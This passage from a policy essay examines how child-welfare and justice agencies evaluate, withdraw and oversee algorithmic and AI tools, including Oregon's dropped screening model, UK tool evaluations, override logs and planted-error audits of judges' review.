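Eckerd Connects, the nonprofit that developed the program, replied that the scores measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and had never been probabilities. It said the wording on the department's portal was confusing. Eckerd also blamed errors in the state's data, and recommended that experienced reviewers, not front-line caseworkers, use the scores. All of this may be true, but testing before launch should have revealed it.

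Oregon's decision is harder to learn from. Hotline workers at the Oregon Department of Human Services had used a model based on Allegheny's since 2018. It estimated whether, within two years, a child would appear in another report that the hotline sent for investigation, and whether the child would enter care. Oregon had tried to avoid two of the main complaints about Allegheny's model by using only child-welfare data and including a statistical correction for racial bias.

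In May 2022 the department told staff that, after "extensive analysis", it would drop the tool at the end of June to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that a spokesman gave a more mundane reason, that the algorithm would not work with the state's new screening process. He would not describe the disparities or explain the decision further. If the correction for bias had failed, every county considering a similar tool needed to know. Oregon had also paused a second tool, meant to help decide when children in foster care could go home, because the data were inadequate.

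The replacement was Structured Decision Making, a set of questions that staff answer by hand. The hotline had a manual for it dated February 2024. Its existing use in other states doesn't show that it is fairer or more accurate than the algorithm. Whoever withdraws a tool should compare it with its replacement, just as they should have compared it with the alternatives when they bought it.

In late 2019, the London borough of Hackney dropped a system for identifying families who might need early help. According to Community Care, the system had not "realised the expected benefits". Agencies can stop using these tools, but they seldom say beforehand what would make them stop, and they seldom publish the evidence afterwards.

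A tool's past outputs stay in people's files after it is switched off. M-25-21 does not require an agency that discontinues a tool to revisit earlier decisions. If a council found that its transcription tool had been adding phrases nobody said, the children's guardians and parents' lawyers would need to know which statements relied on it, and the council could tell them only if it had kept a list. Staff would also have to work without the tool for a while, which would be harder the longer they had relied on it.

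### Forty-five tools, seven evaluations

British courts and advice services have even less public evidence. Only seven of the 45 tools in Sargeant's review had any public evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Some of the other 38 are still in development, and suppliers may have tested others privately. But a mother's lawyer who wants to know how often a tool makes mistakes will usually find no published answer.

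Existing evaluations mostly measure how much time staff say a tool saved and whether they liked its output. These measures can miss omissions, because a social worker may not notice what the tool left out. Sargeant found no study of how AI had affected people in the UK justice system whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Judicial guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, yet no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had examined whether that oversight works.

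General-purpose assistants such as Copilot are harder to test. Outsiders cannot inspect how they work, so they can only feed in documents and study what comes out. A supplier may also change the underlying model, so a council's earlier test results may no longer apply. M-25-21 requires reassessment after significant changes and warns agencies to make sure that developers have not relied on the test data. A council could keep a private set of old, anonymised recordings and files and run them through the tool after every update.

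On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales confirmed that judges may use only approved tools and that no AI may decide a case, according to TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026). An approved list gives the judiciary control because it can remove a tool from the list. How much the list protects families depends on the evidence required for a tool's approval.

### Checking the reviewers

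Testing a tool on its own does not show how well people catch its mistakes. There are four main proposals for finding out, and agencies have more experience with some than with others.

The first measure is to log overrides. Allegheny already does part of this by requiring a written reason when a supervisor closes a high-risk report. A count alone is of little use. A good entry would record what the tool showed, which version produced it, what the person decided and why, and what happened to the family later. The family's outcome is most often missing. Managers may also use the log to question anyone who disagrees with the tool, and people would then stop disagreeing. Courts should therefore study the entries in bulk and not use them in decisions about a judge's career.

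Another proposal is for the judge to record a provisional view before she sees the AI's output. If her decision changes afterwards, someone can ask whether the AI gave her a good reason. This works for a draft judgment or a risk score but not for a summary, because a judge who has read enough of the file to form a view no longer needs one. The court would also need a rule about who may see these notes, because a father who learned that the judge had written "likely adoption" before the closing speeches would say that she had already made up her mind.

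Planted errors measure oversight most directly. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. A court could put 20 known mistakes into summaries of closed cases and ask judges to check them. The result would also give an estimate of the real mistakes that judges miss:

real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If judges find 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and 35 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the judges missed about 15 of them. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The exercise must not use live cases, because a planted error that nobody removed could lead to a family losing their child.

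Sargeant found no UK evaluation of whether oversight works, so probably no British court had published a trial of planted errors or provisional views by mid-2026. The nearest thing to such a test in child protection happened by accident, when a software fault showed Allegheny's screeners the wrong scores.

Outside audits have the longest record. The audits of Allegheny's tool and the Latin American model both found faults that no screener could have seen from a single case, but neither group of auditors could make the authorities respond to its findings or publish them. The federal memoranda set a weaker standard, since the independent reviewer can work in another part of the same agency.

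An audit would be more effective if the tool's contract gave the auditor a right to publish the findings, and if the agency had to suspend the tool whenever the agency failed to answer serious findings by a fixed date. Few councils could afford to commission an audit alone. According to the Nuffield Foundation, Parker has called for a national centre to study what works in public-sector AI. Such a centre could test a transcription tool once for all the councils that use it.
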